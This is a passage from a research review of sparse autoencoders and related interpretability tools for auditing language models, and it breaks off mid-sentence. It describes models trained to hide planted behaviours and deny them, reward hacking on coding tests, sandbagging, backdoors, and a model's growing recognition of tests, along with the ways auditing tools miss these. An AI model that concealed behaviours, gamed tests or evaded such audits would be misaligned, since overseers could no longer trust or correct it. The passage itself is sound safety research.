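The logit lens shows which tokens the model would predict if its computation ended at a middle layer. The researchers prefilled answers by writing the opening words, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model continue. For the last method, they had the model write the user's turns, where its training to keep the secret seems to have less effect.

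SAE labels were clearly the best way to read the user's gender from the activations. For the other two secrets, at least one simpler method did better than the SAE. Prefilling and writing the user's message beat every tool that reads activations, and neither needs access to the model's internals.

Almost no method revealed the secret word when the researchers asked for it directly. The model can refuse such a question without using the word internally, so the activations may not contain it. When the researchers made ordinary requests for hints, the auditor guessed the word 42% of the time without a tool and 85% of the time with the tokens closest to SAE latents. The logit lens and the tokens closest to the activation did equally well. With the latents' automatic labels, the auditor succeeded only 62% of the time, so the labels left out information that the SAE had captured.

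These secrets are easier to find than a real unknown. The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, and for gender there were only two possible answers. An earlier version of the experiment did not mix unrelated conversations into the training data for the word and gender models. In that version, the tools that read activations did unrealistically well at finding the word, because the narrow training had left traces of it throughout the activations. A secret that arises by accident in ordinary training may leave fainter traces.

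### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench is a larger test in which the auditor starts with much less information. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama-3.3-70B, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that show it or on invented documents that describe it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which makes 56 models in all.

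The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts and collected the audited model's responses. Success rose to 58.0% when the audited model continued pieces of raw text, 53.2% when it wrote the user's messages and 51.6% when it continued prefilled answers. SAEs helped little on any type of model. Steering the audited model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, because it often reported faults it didn't have and the agent followed these false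 leads.

The SAE did make a large difference in one case. The model had been trained on documents to criticise proposals to regulate AI, and had received the weaker training against confessing. The agent found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting, but in 8 with the SAE. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government were active on ordinary prompts, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. This is how SAE-based discovery is supposed to work, but other tools did better. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 with the tools that generated prompts for raw text or prefilled answers.

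In other cases, the SAE supplied a clue that the agent failed to use. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returns the answers expected by the tests. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". Seeing that a clue fits a known behaviour is much easier than working out the behaviour from the clue. A more capable agent might narrow this gap.

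The design also put the SAE at a disadvantage. The agent received one fixed list of latents, computed from 50 general prompts, and could not run the SAE on its own prompts. The prompt generators could produce up to 100 new prompts at a time and accept hints about what to try. A fixed list has little chance of revealing a behaviour that appears only in special situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and no tool that used the model's internals helped the agent find this. When the model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

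However, activation oracles had the same restriction and still did better than SAEs. The result also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On models that were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on chat by more than about two percentage points. Talking to a model isn't always enough either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which auditors who could see only inputs and outputs failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

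### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. A language model read responses to tens of thousands of prompts, picked out unexpected behaviour, and edited the prompts to find its cause.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a piece of code and, in 26 of 30 responses, said that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. Misleading names in the code caused most of these errors. When the investigating model changed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

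The researchers then tested whether SAEs help predict such results. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the model's behaviour, then estimated how likely the claim was to be true. It could also choose tokens and see the labels of the 15 strongest latents on each. Its predictions were no better than when it only read the conversation. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders did not help either, and the results were similar when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions.

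The tools usually described the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but both were already visible in the conversation, and the tools almost never indicated that one caused the other. In the coding example, the cause was in the prompt. A planted behaviour is easier to spot because it can activate concepts that the prompt doesn't contain, such as AI regulation in response to a general question.

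Defenders of SAEs can reply that the tool is meant to suggest hypotheses, while this experiment tests whether it helps to judge them. To address this reply, Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. One of the four was planning a rhyme in advance. That guess is less impressive in 2026 than before Lindsey and colleagues published their finding, since a newer model may have learned about it in training.

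Their own procedure also competes with SAEs. It produced thousands of explanations of unexpected behaviour, each supported by experiments, for about $1 to $2 per investigation. It doesn't need access to activations, but it does need a prompt edit that isolates the suspected cause. Such an edit may not exist for some questions, such as whether a model silently recognised a test.

### Audits before release

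Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) reports what the company believed was the first audit of a leading model's internals before release. Researchers trained an SAE on a version of the model from partway through its later training, then compared how strong each latent was in an early version and in the final one.

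One set of prompts put the model in invented situations that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. On these prompts, the latent that grew most was one for fake or suspicious content. The researchers measured this latent before the model had written anything, so its growth could not simply reflect the model's remarks about being tested. Latents for fiction and machine-generated text also grew on some of the test sets.

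Someone still had to notice what these latents had in common. The top ten for the same prompts also included latents for word fragments, document formatting and JavaScript. The researchers wrote their own labels for the latents they found most interesting, replacing the automatic ones.

Before the audit, the researchers had already seen Sonnet 4.5 remark more often during training that it was being tested. It made such remarks in more than 80% of its responses to these prompts. The SAE added evidence that the model's internal recognition of tests had also grown, including its recognition before it wrote a response.

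The SAE also supplied directions for steering, and Anthropic did include baselines for these. Directions from pairs of contrasting prompts worked as well as the SAE's, as the Google DeepMind team later emphasised. Steering against ten random latents caused no misaligned actions, so the effect didn't come just from disturbing the model. For the comparison of the two versions, the researchers also tried a method without an SAE. When they exaggerated the differences between the two versions' next-token predictions, statements that the model was in a test appeared more often, and often earlier.

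Without steering, the latents explained only a little of the model's behaviour. Among responses that did not mention a test, the latents' strength predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. The researchers also found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that had changed, but they warned that their experiments could have missed deception.

Anthropic also used SAEs on later models. To investigate the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6, it tried SAE latents, activation oracles and graphs of how latents affect one another. *Section 4b*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that researchers chose latents for reward hacking, deception, distress and awareness of tests, and used them to monitor samples of the model's responses during training. Because the researchers had named these concepts in advance, they were detecting known concepts rather than discovering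 new ones, and a linear probe might work equally well. Another summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, adds that the SAEs may have been too small to capture everything relevant.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that most case studies in system cards don't show what an investigator could have learned by reading the transcript alone. Without that baseline, readers generally can't tell how much the tools added. They also warn about claims that, for example, a model regarded getting around its permissions as legitimate. Such a claim is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it considered the action illegitimate, and a latent's activation is limited evidence of that. They still consider the tools valuable because no other method provides evidence about a model's internal states, but they would treat causal claims as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the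 prompt or the activations.

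## How complete and reliable are the concepts they list?

An SAE can fail at discovery by leaving out concepts that a model represents, or by listing concepts that the model doesn't represent. Both errors are hard to measure in a real model because nobody has the correct list. Researchers have therefore tested SAEs on artificial data whose concepts are known, and have trained deliberately weakened SAEs to see whether their scores fall.

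### Missing the rare concepts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, each with its own random direction. Each activation contained about 20 features. They gave every SAE 3,200 latents and had it use about 20 at a time, matching the true numbers. They then compared each feature's direction with that of the closest latent, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

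In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the features, while three other designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7 to 9%. Yet all four accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. Almost all the features they recovered were common ones.

The reconstructions could be good despite such short lists because the features' frequencies were so uneven. The most common 9% of features make up about 59% of all occurrences, and the rarest half make up less than 1%, so an SAE that misses the rarest half loses almost nothing in reconstruction. This is a serious weakness in a discovery tool, because people are more likely to have overlooked a rare concept than a common one.

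Even when all features were equally common, three of the four designs recovered almost none of them. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, though it still accounted for about 67% of the variance. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it limits the number of active latents in every activation, which leaves less room for wrong solutions. BatchTopK limits only the average over a batch.

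It is unclear how well these results carry over to language models. The artificial features appeared independently of one another, whereas real concepts often occur together. Results also vary a lot between artificial datasets. *Beyond SAEs* tested TopK with 768 dimensions and equally common features. TopK's directions had an average similarity of 0.98 to the true ones with 3,072 features, but only 0.18 with 12,288. TopK therefore failed with 16 features per dimension in this test, although it succeeded with 32 per dimension in Korznikov and colleagues' test. *Beyond SAEs* says it is unknown which setting is closest to a real model.

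A theorem from three of the researchers who made the case for using SAEs for discovery also predicts that common concepts come first. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model really does build its activations from a sparse set of concepts, and that the SAE allows a suitable number of active latents. Rank the concepts by frequency, so that p₁ is the share of inputs with the most common one. An SAE with m latents and a nearly optimal reconstruction is then sure to recover concept i, to a good approximation, if

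pᵢ ≥ C × (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + …)

Here C is a constant, and the sum in brackets is the total frequency of the concepts that don't fit into a list of length m. A longer list makes the sum smaller, so the SAE recovers rarer concepts. But if the frequencies fall off as 1/i², an SAE with 100 times as many latents is guaranteed to recover only about 10 times as many concepts. In the researchers' simulations, SAEs recovered far more than the theorem guarantees.

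### General concepts with gaps

An SAE can also list a concept but miss many of its instances. In feature absorption, the latent for a general concept stays inactive on some examples because more specific latents activate on them instead.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg give an example from SAEs trained on one of Google's embedding models. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent responded to inputs beginning with "a", including 88% to 100% of those beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as". In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent still responded to every "ah" input, but to only 24% of "ab" inputs, 34% of "ap" inputs and 39% of "as" inputs. Separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the rest. Someone who read only the texts that activate the general latent might label it "begins with a" and would have no reason to suspect the gaps.

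Training for sparsity encourages this. Suppose the model represents "begins with a" by a direction g and "begins with ab" by a direction s. The activation for "about" then includes g + s, and an SAE with one latent for each direction needs both latents to reconstruct that sum. If the specific latent has the direction g + s instead, it can reconstruct the sum equally well by itself, and the general latent can stay off. The "ab" latent in the example had learned such a mixture, with weights of about 0.85 on "ab" and 0.36 on "a".

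This could mislead an auditor. Suppose a model deceives people mainly about money, and a latent for financial fraud has absorbed those cases from a latent for deception. The deception latent would then be inactive in most cases where the model deceives, and the auditor might conclude that the model is honest.

Allowing too few active latents makes such mixtures more likely. Peng and colleagues compare an SAE to a person with a tiny vocabulary who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word for the pair would save space, but the person couldn't describe a tree on its own. In their experiments, the general "a" concept became harder to find as SAEs grew, then reappeared in the largest ones. This dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use 128 latents at a time, as the largest did, instead of 32 or 64. They suspect that overly strict sparsity is the main reason general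 latents break up.

Korznikov and colleagues' results on SynthSAEBench, a more realistic artificial dataset, also depended on the number of active latents, and the right number for a real model is unknown. Raising the number from 20 to 100 increased the average similarity between the true directions and the closest learned ones from 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK, and from 0.32 to 0.49 for BatchTopK.

### SAEs with random parts

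A false find is a latent that looks meaningful but corresponds to nothing the model uses. To learn whether standard tests can expose such latents, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with an important part fixed, or nearly fixed, at random values. They tried three versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change. The SAE learns only when to activate each one.
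- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to. The SAE learns the activation thresholds and the directions.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The best of these versions scored almost as well as fully trained SAEs. To measure interpretability, the researchers tested how accurately a language model could use a latent's label to tell which texts activate it. The accuracy was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a trained SAE. Probes on a single latent scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for a trained SAE, and the scores for editing facts were 0.73 and 0.72, respectively.

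These frozen scores come from different versions, though, and no single version matched the trained SAE on every metric. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents.

| Test | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder | Soft-frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Probe on one latent (accuracy) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
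| Probe on five latents (accuracy) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Across two SAE designs and three model layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training therefore helps, but less than one would expect if these scores measured how well an SAE had found a model's concepts.

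Some of the comparisons have little power to distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. The editing score averages one score for changing the intended fact and another for leaving other facts unchanged. An edit that does nothing gets 0 for the first and 1 for the second, so it scores 0.5 overall. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, trained and frozen SAEs all scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so none edited well enough for the comparison to be very informative.

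The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests, because its directions can still learn a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. But when the researchers required a similarity of 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the single-latent probing score to 0.64. SAEs whose directions had barely changed still scored fairly well on standard tests.

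For probing, part of the reason is that the list is long. The SAEs on Gemma had 73,728 latents, and the test picks the one that best separates the examples. With so many to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

Another control changes the language model instead of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found interpretable latents even in untrained transformers with random weights. One possible explanation is that text itself consists of sparse concepts and a random network preserves much of this structure. For example, a random network still produces similar activations each time it processes the word "Monday", so a latent can learn to respond to it.

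A latent of this kind identifies a real pattern in the text but doesn't show what the model has learned. This matters little to someone using an SAE to study headlines or speeches, but an auditor needs evidence that the model uses the concept. An interpretable label can't provide that evidence, but steering and other interventions can, as they did for the "rabbit" latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Are the tests to blame?

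Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. If the tests are at fault, a better test should distinguish trained SAEs from random ones.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found two tests for images that reliably separated trained SAEs from untrained ones. None of the other measures they tried did so. The first test looked for small groups of latents that together matched attributes people had marked in photographs. For the second, they created pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one, and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off as expected.

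The result supports the defence of SAEs, but the tests rely on attributes that people have already labelled. They can show that an SAE is generally good at finding concepts, but not whether an unfamiliar latent is real, which a researcher looking for unknown concepts needs to know. Klotz and colleagues also found that larger SAEs matched the attributes better but tended to respond less reliably when an attribute changed. Using a larger SAE can therefore reduce misses while making individual latents less trustworthy.

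Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend checking each discovered concept without the SAE. This can remove concepts that matched by chance, but it can't recover rare concepts that the SAE didn't list.

### Training the same SAE twice

SAE training starts from random values, so SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings can produce quite different lists of concepts. *Beyond SAEs* compared three training runs of an ordinary ReLU SAE with 12,288 latents on CLIP, an image model. Only about 4,000 latents had a close match (average cosine similarity above 0.7) in the other two runs.

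The remaining 8,000 latents might be real concepts, with each run finding a different part of a very long list. Researchers could then train several SAEs and combine the results. Or many of the latents might be accidents of training. On artificial data, methods whose runs agreed more also recovered the true directions better, with a correlation of 0.90. Disagreement is therefore a warning sign, though it doesn't show that any particular unmatched latent is false. Several runs could also learn the same mixture of concepts, so agreement doesn't guarantee that a latent is correct.

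*Beyond SAEs* introduces ConSDL, a method designed to give similar results each time. Like Barin-Pacela and colleagues' method, it replaces the encoder with sparse coding, but adds two corrections. After choosing the active latents, it recalculates their strengths without the L1 penalty. It also discourages latents that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues had found that sparse coding learned poor directions when there were many concepts, and these corrections address that problem. On Pythia-160M, plain sparse coding left 9,767 of 12,288 latents permanently inactive. Recalculating the strengths brought all of them back into use, but about 3,200 were near-duplicates, which the second correction removed.

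On artificial data, ConSDL recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those with many rare features. On real models, it was also more consistent than SAEs, but the improvement was smaller. The average similarity between directions from different runs was 0.84, which is 17.6% higher than the average of six SAE designs but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. On CLIP, ConSDL found about 9,000 latents that recurred across runs, compared with 4,000 for the ordinary SAE. Some were more specific versions of the SAE's concepts. For example, the SAE had one latent for beer bottles, while ConSDL had separate ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in a glass.

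Greater consistency did not make the latents better detectors. On Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, probes on one or five ConSDL latents did about as well as probes on SAE latents. ConSDL also takes more computation to train than an SAE, and the researchers tested it only on fairly small models.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg defend ordinary SAEs by comparing the latents learned across sizes and datasets. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents also appeared in every larger SAE. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. These matches can't be due to chance, since random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never have a similarity above 0.7.

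This is good evidence that SAEs learn some stable structure, especially for common concepts. But between 41% and 74% of the directions had no match when the training text changed. The experiments also used models that represent whole texts, so they support using SAEs to study collections of text more directly than using them to study a chatbot's internal computations.

### Do researchers need a learned list?

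A model's own MLP neurons avoid several of these problems. Their number is fixed, so nobody has to choose the length or sparsity of the list, and there is no second network whose results depend on random starting values. Each neuron is also, by definition, part of the model's computation. Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, and several now think this was largely a mistake.

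Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

Cammarata's explanation is that neurons expand from one concept to related ones during training. One neuron started by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it mixed unrelated concepts.

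The 90% figure is preliminary, and Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included. A theory that allows jobs to be related through a long chain of steps is also hard to refute. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts, who helped create AxBench, considers the essay little more than a hunch.

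Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used a different measure that considers both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B was active on prompts about password cracking and about the Gospels, which seem unrelated. In both cases it added "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic label, based on the texts that activate it, did not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

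Tigges and colleagues tested whether descriptions of neurons are accurate enough to be useful. Given a description, a language model could tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. This is weak evidence, because partly random SAEs reached 87% on a similar test. The language model could also simulate the neuron's activity from the description, which is stronger evidence. When the researchers switched off a neuron and used the simulation in its place, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

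Neurons don't provide a complete list of concepts either. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so no single neuron stands for the fact, although the neurons involved generally represent related concepts. Cammarata found that neurons in smaller image models cover broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger models have neurons for particular kinds of car. The list would therefore miss any concept narrower than those the neurons represent. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that for AlexNet, an image model from 2012, principal components gave more complete and understandable explanations than neurons did. Cammarata might attribute this to the model's age, since ordinary design improvements made the neurons of another old image model much clearer.

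The list of active neurons can also be very long, especially for an investigator who wants to read everything that matters in a large model. Tigges and colleagues found that keeping only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons they tested raised one model's prediction error by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the blogger inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same error limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold.

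The method in *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) is another alternative that, like using neurons, needs no training. It groups tokens by which numbers in their activations are positive and which are negative. The resulting lists ranged from about 37,000 to 682,000 concepts, depending on the model and where in it the activations came from. For Mistral 7B, the method found 37,327 concepts in the initial representations of tokens and 81,006 at a later layer. The length of such a list is therefore weak evidence of how many concepts a model has.

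Neurons have already helped with a safety task close to the one SAEs are meant for. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Some of the models had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. Because finetuning starts from the original model's neurons, the auditor could compare the two models without training an SAE on either. But this method requires access to the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

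## How could the discovery claim be tested?

In arguing that SAEs are good at discovering unknown concepts, Peng and colleagues don't say how many an SAE should find or which tools it should beat. A version of the claim that could turn out to be false is:

*At equal cost, people with an SAE find more true, relevant variables that they had not listed beforehand than people with the best other tools.*

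"Had not listed beforehand" means that everyone writes down their guesses before using a tool, and those guesses don't count as discoveries. Otherwise, people would have to judge afterwards whether a discovery had surprised them, which is hard to do in hindsight. "Relevant" means that the variable bears on a question the organisers set at the start, such as what makes a model refuse a request. Without this condition, an SAE could score well just by having thousands of latents for punctuation. The organisers should also choose the other tools before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick a weak tool for the comparison.

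### What to measure

A test of this claim needs four measurements:

- **Discovery recall** is the number of relevant variables a method finds, divided by the number that exist.
- **Precision** is the share of the method's candidates that turn out to be true and relevant.
- **Cost** includes training the SAE, labelling its latents, reading the labels and checking the candidates.
- **Marginal finds** are the true, relevant variables that a method finds and all the other methods miss.

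Counting the concepts that a new tool finds and the others miss would measure what it adds for someone who already has the others. The "quiver of arrows" test measured the same thing for detection.

Jiang and colleagues measured something close to the first three when they hid odd pairings in a collection of texts, had a judge check the SAE's hypotheses, and compared costs. They also tested whether an SAE could recover known differences between datasets, such as the genres of films or the tone of a model's answers. GPT-5 scored the top five latents against the true difference, giving 1 for a match and 0.5 for a related concept. The average scores were 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. But a language model could probably name a film's genre from its description, so a good score may include few marginal finds.

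### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose 200 variables affect a model's answers, and only the organisers of a test have the list. A language model that reads the data, but not the activations, correctly guesses 150 of them. Researchers then study the model's neurons and find 20 more. Finally, they train an SAE, which finds 120 of the 200.

The language model had already guessed 95 of those 120. Of the other 25, the neurons had revealed 17, so the SAE adds 8.

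| Method, in order of use | New variables | Total found | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model guessing from the data | 150 | 150 | 75% |
| Neurons | 20 | 170 | 85% |
| SAE | 8 | 178 | 89% |

The SAE finds 60% of the variables on its own, but adding it to the other methods raises total recall by only four percentage points. Still, the 8 variables it adds are more than a quarter of the 30 that all the other methods missed.

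How much the SAE adds depends on the order in which the methods are used. If the researchers had used the SAE before the neurons, it would have added 25 variables and raised the total to 87.5%. Someone with the resources for only one method of reading activations should therefore choose the SAE, provided it takes no more resources than studying neurons. The claim would be true in this example, although the SAE adds little for someone who already uses neurons.

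Precision affects the cost. If the SAE produced 400 candidates to find its 120 variables, someone had to check and reject the other 280. Suppose the training, reading and checking cost $4,000 in total, or $500 for each of the 8 marginal finds. The organisers would then need to know whether spending another $4,000 on guesses by the language model would have found more than 8 variables. They might also decide in advance to weight some variables more heavily, since one hidden tendency to deceive users could matter more than seven punctuation habits.

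### What to compare it with

Each of the main controls tests a different explanation for an SAE's success.

| Control | What it would mean if the control did as well as the SAE |
|---|---|
| Language model that reads the data | Nobody needed to look at the activations |
| Language model agent that reads activations | The activations helped, but the SAE was unnecessary |
| The model's own neurons | Nobody needed to train a second network |
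| Principal components | A much simpler list of directions was enough |
| SAE with random parts | The finds came from having a long list and a good labeller, not from what the SAE had learned |

The SAE with random parts is important because Korznikov and colleagues found that such SAEs score almost as well as trained ones on several standard tests. An activation can't have more principal components than dimensions, so in a model with 512-dimensional activations they would provide at most 512 candidates, compared with 8,192 from a typical SAE. Giving every team the same budget for checking candidates would make the comparison fairer.

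### Models whose variables are known

Recall is easiest to measure in a model trained on a board game, because a program can work out the position of every piece from the moves. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) scored SAEs this way on Othello-GPT and a similar chess model. The chess model was trained on 16 million human games, written as text, and 99.8% of the moves it predicts are legal.

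The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game. They wrote a list of properties, such as "there is a knight on f3", with 768 combinations of piece and square for chess and 128 for Othello. To measure coverage, they found the single latent that best detects each property and averaged these latents' F1 scores. To measure board reconstruction, they selected every latent that was right at least 95% of the time when it indicated a property, then used these latents together to rebuild the board in new games.

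| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many latents respond to combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Suppose such a latent is active only in positions with a white pawn on e4, but in just 30% of them. Its F1 for the pawn is only 0.46, despite perfect precision. Several such latents can together cover most of the positions with the pawn. A person reading their labels would see many particular combinations and might not realise that the model also tracks each square separately.

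The coverage score for Othello may be misleadingly low. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, reran the tests on eight types of SAE and found that the scoring program leaves out empty squares but still divides by a total that includes them. The highest possible score is therefore 128/192, or 0.667. If the 0.52 in the table has the same ceiling, the average F1 for the properties the program scores is about 0.78. The linear probes' 0.99 is above this ceiling, so the ceiling can't apply to them, and the real gap between probes and SAEs would be smaller than the table suggests.

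Other scores are misleadingly high. Karvonen and colleagues also listed properties that matter for chess strategy, and one latent had an F1 of 0.96 for detecting whether the player still had a queen. But an SAE on an untrained model scored 0.93, probably because players tend to lose their queens as the game goes on, and even random activations carry information about the move number. The result for en passant, a special pawn capture, is much more convincing, because the F1 was 0.90 for the trained model and 0.06 for the untrained one. Pieces that haven't moved cause a similar problem. At the first layer, where the chess model has computed little about the board, including pieces on their starting squares raised the reconstruction score from 0.01 to 0.52.

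A low score may also be due to the model itself. Linear probes for forks and pins, two common chess tactics, had F1 scores of only 0.68 and 0.67, so the model may not represent these tactics as directions at all. Shi and colleagues add that the list can leave out variables that the model uses.

Later researchers have mostly used the scores to compare or select SAEs. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of how a chess model imitates players of different strengths, reports using 93 labelled concepts to check that SAEs had captured something about chess. The scores are not very sensitive, though. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found no significant differences between five SAE designs.

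Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, applied the chess test to neurons. Neurons in one layer of an ordinary model had a coverage of 0.356. A model trained with 8,192 neurons in each layer reached 0.53, compared with 0.45 for an SAE on a model with a quarter as many neurons. The two setups had about the same total number of parameters. This result helps someone designing a new model, but not an auditor examining an existing one.

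Cao and colleagues also looked for illegal Othello moves without using labels. They measured the distance between activations on consecutive turns and treated an unusually short distance as a sign of an illegal move. This gave an AUROC of about 0.68 on raw activations and 0.75 on the latents of the best SAE, while a linear probe trained on labelled moves reached 0.94. SAEs therefore helped when there were no labels, but the researchers already knew they were looking for illegal moves.

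### Withholding the list

None of these experiments tests discovery, because the researchers used their own list of variables to pick the best latent out of thousands. Coverage measures whether an SAE contains a latent for a variable, not whether anyone would notice it. To test discovery, the organisers would keep the list secret, give each team the model, some games and one set of tools, and ask it to describe the variables the model uses. A program could then check each description on new games.

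Anyone who knows chess could guess most of the list, so the organisers might do better to invent a game with unfamiliar rules and replace the names of the squares with random symbols. They should also include variables like "mine" and "yours", which people once overlooked. Karvonen and colleagues report that their latents usually tracked pieces relative to the player whose turn it was. But they only used activations from just before white's moves, when "mine" and "white" mean the same thing, so we can't tell from their scores which of the two an SAE has learned.

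The organisers' list will probably be incomplete too. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) trained SAEs and transcoders on a model that plays Othello on a 6-by-6 board, then tried to describe each latent with rules built from a list of facts about the game. For the SAEs, the rules matched 35.8% of latents almost perfectly at the first layer but only 6.8% at the last. Zhang estimates that describing 13% to 20% of the latents would require facts missing from the list. Some of these latents may represent variables that nobody has thought of. A test that automatically counted them as errors would lower the SAE's score for discovering unknown concepts, so the organisers need to check finds that aren't on their list, for example by changing the variable and seeing whether the model's moves change as predicted.

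The main weakness of board games as a test is that they are orderly. An Othello model has a small number of exactly defined variables, while a chatbot may have millions with vague boundaries. Success on a board game would show that the method can work, but it might still fail on a chatbot.

### Giving auditors SAEs at random

Auditing models with planted behaviour is closer to how a developer would use an SAE. Sheshadri and colleagues have already compared tools this way, with an AI agent as the auditor. A stronger test would randomly assign auditors to two groups with the same time, money and other tools, and let only one group run the SAE, on any prompt they like. Someone who doesn't know which group each auditor was in would judge the answers.

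The other group could receive an SAE with random parts as a placebo. Its latents would also have plausible labels, so auditors would struggle to tell which version they had. The comparison would separate the benefit of what the SAE has learned from the benefit of having a list of ideas to read. The organisers should also check that nobody has removed latents from the SAE. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 latents in Goodfire's SAE, possibly because Goodfire had removed many harmful latents, which might be the ones an auditor needs.

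The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose auditors succeed in 50% of audits without an SAE, and the organisers want to be able to detect a rise to 70%. The usual formula for the number of audits in each group is

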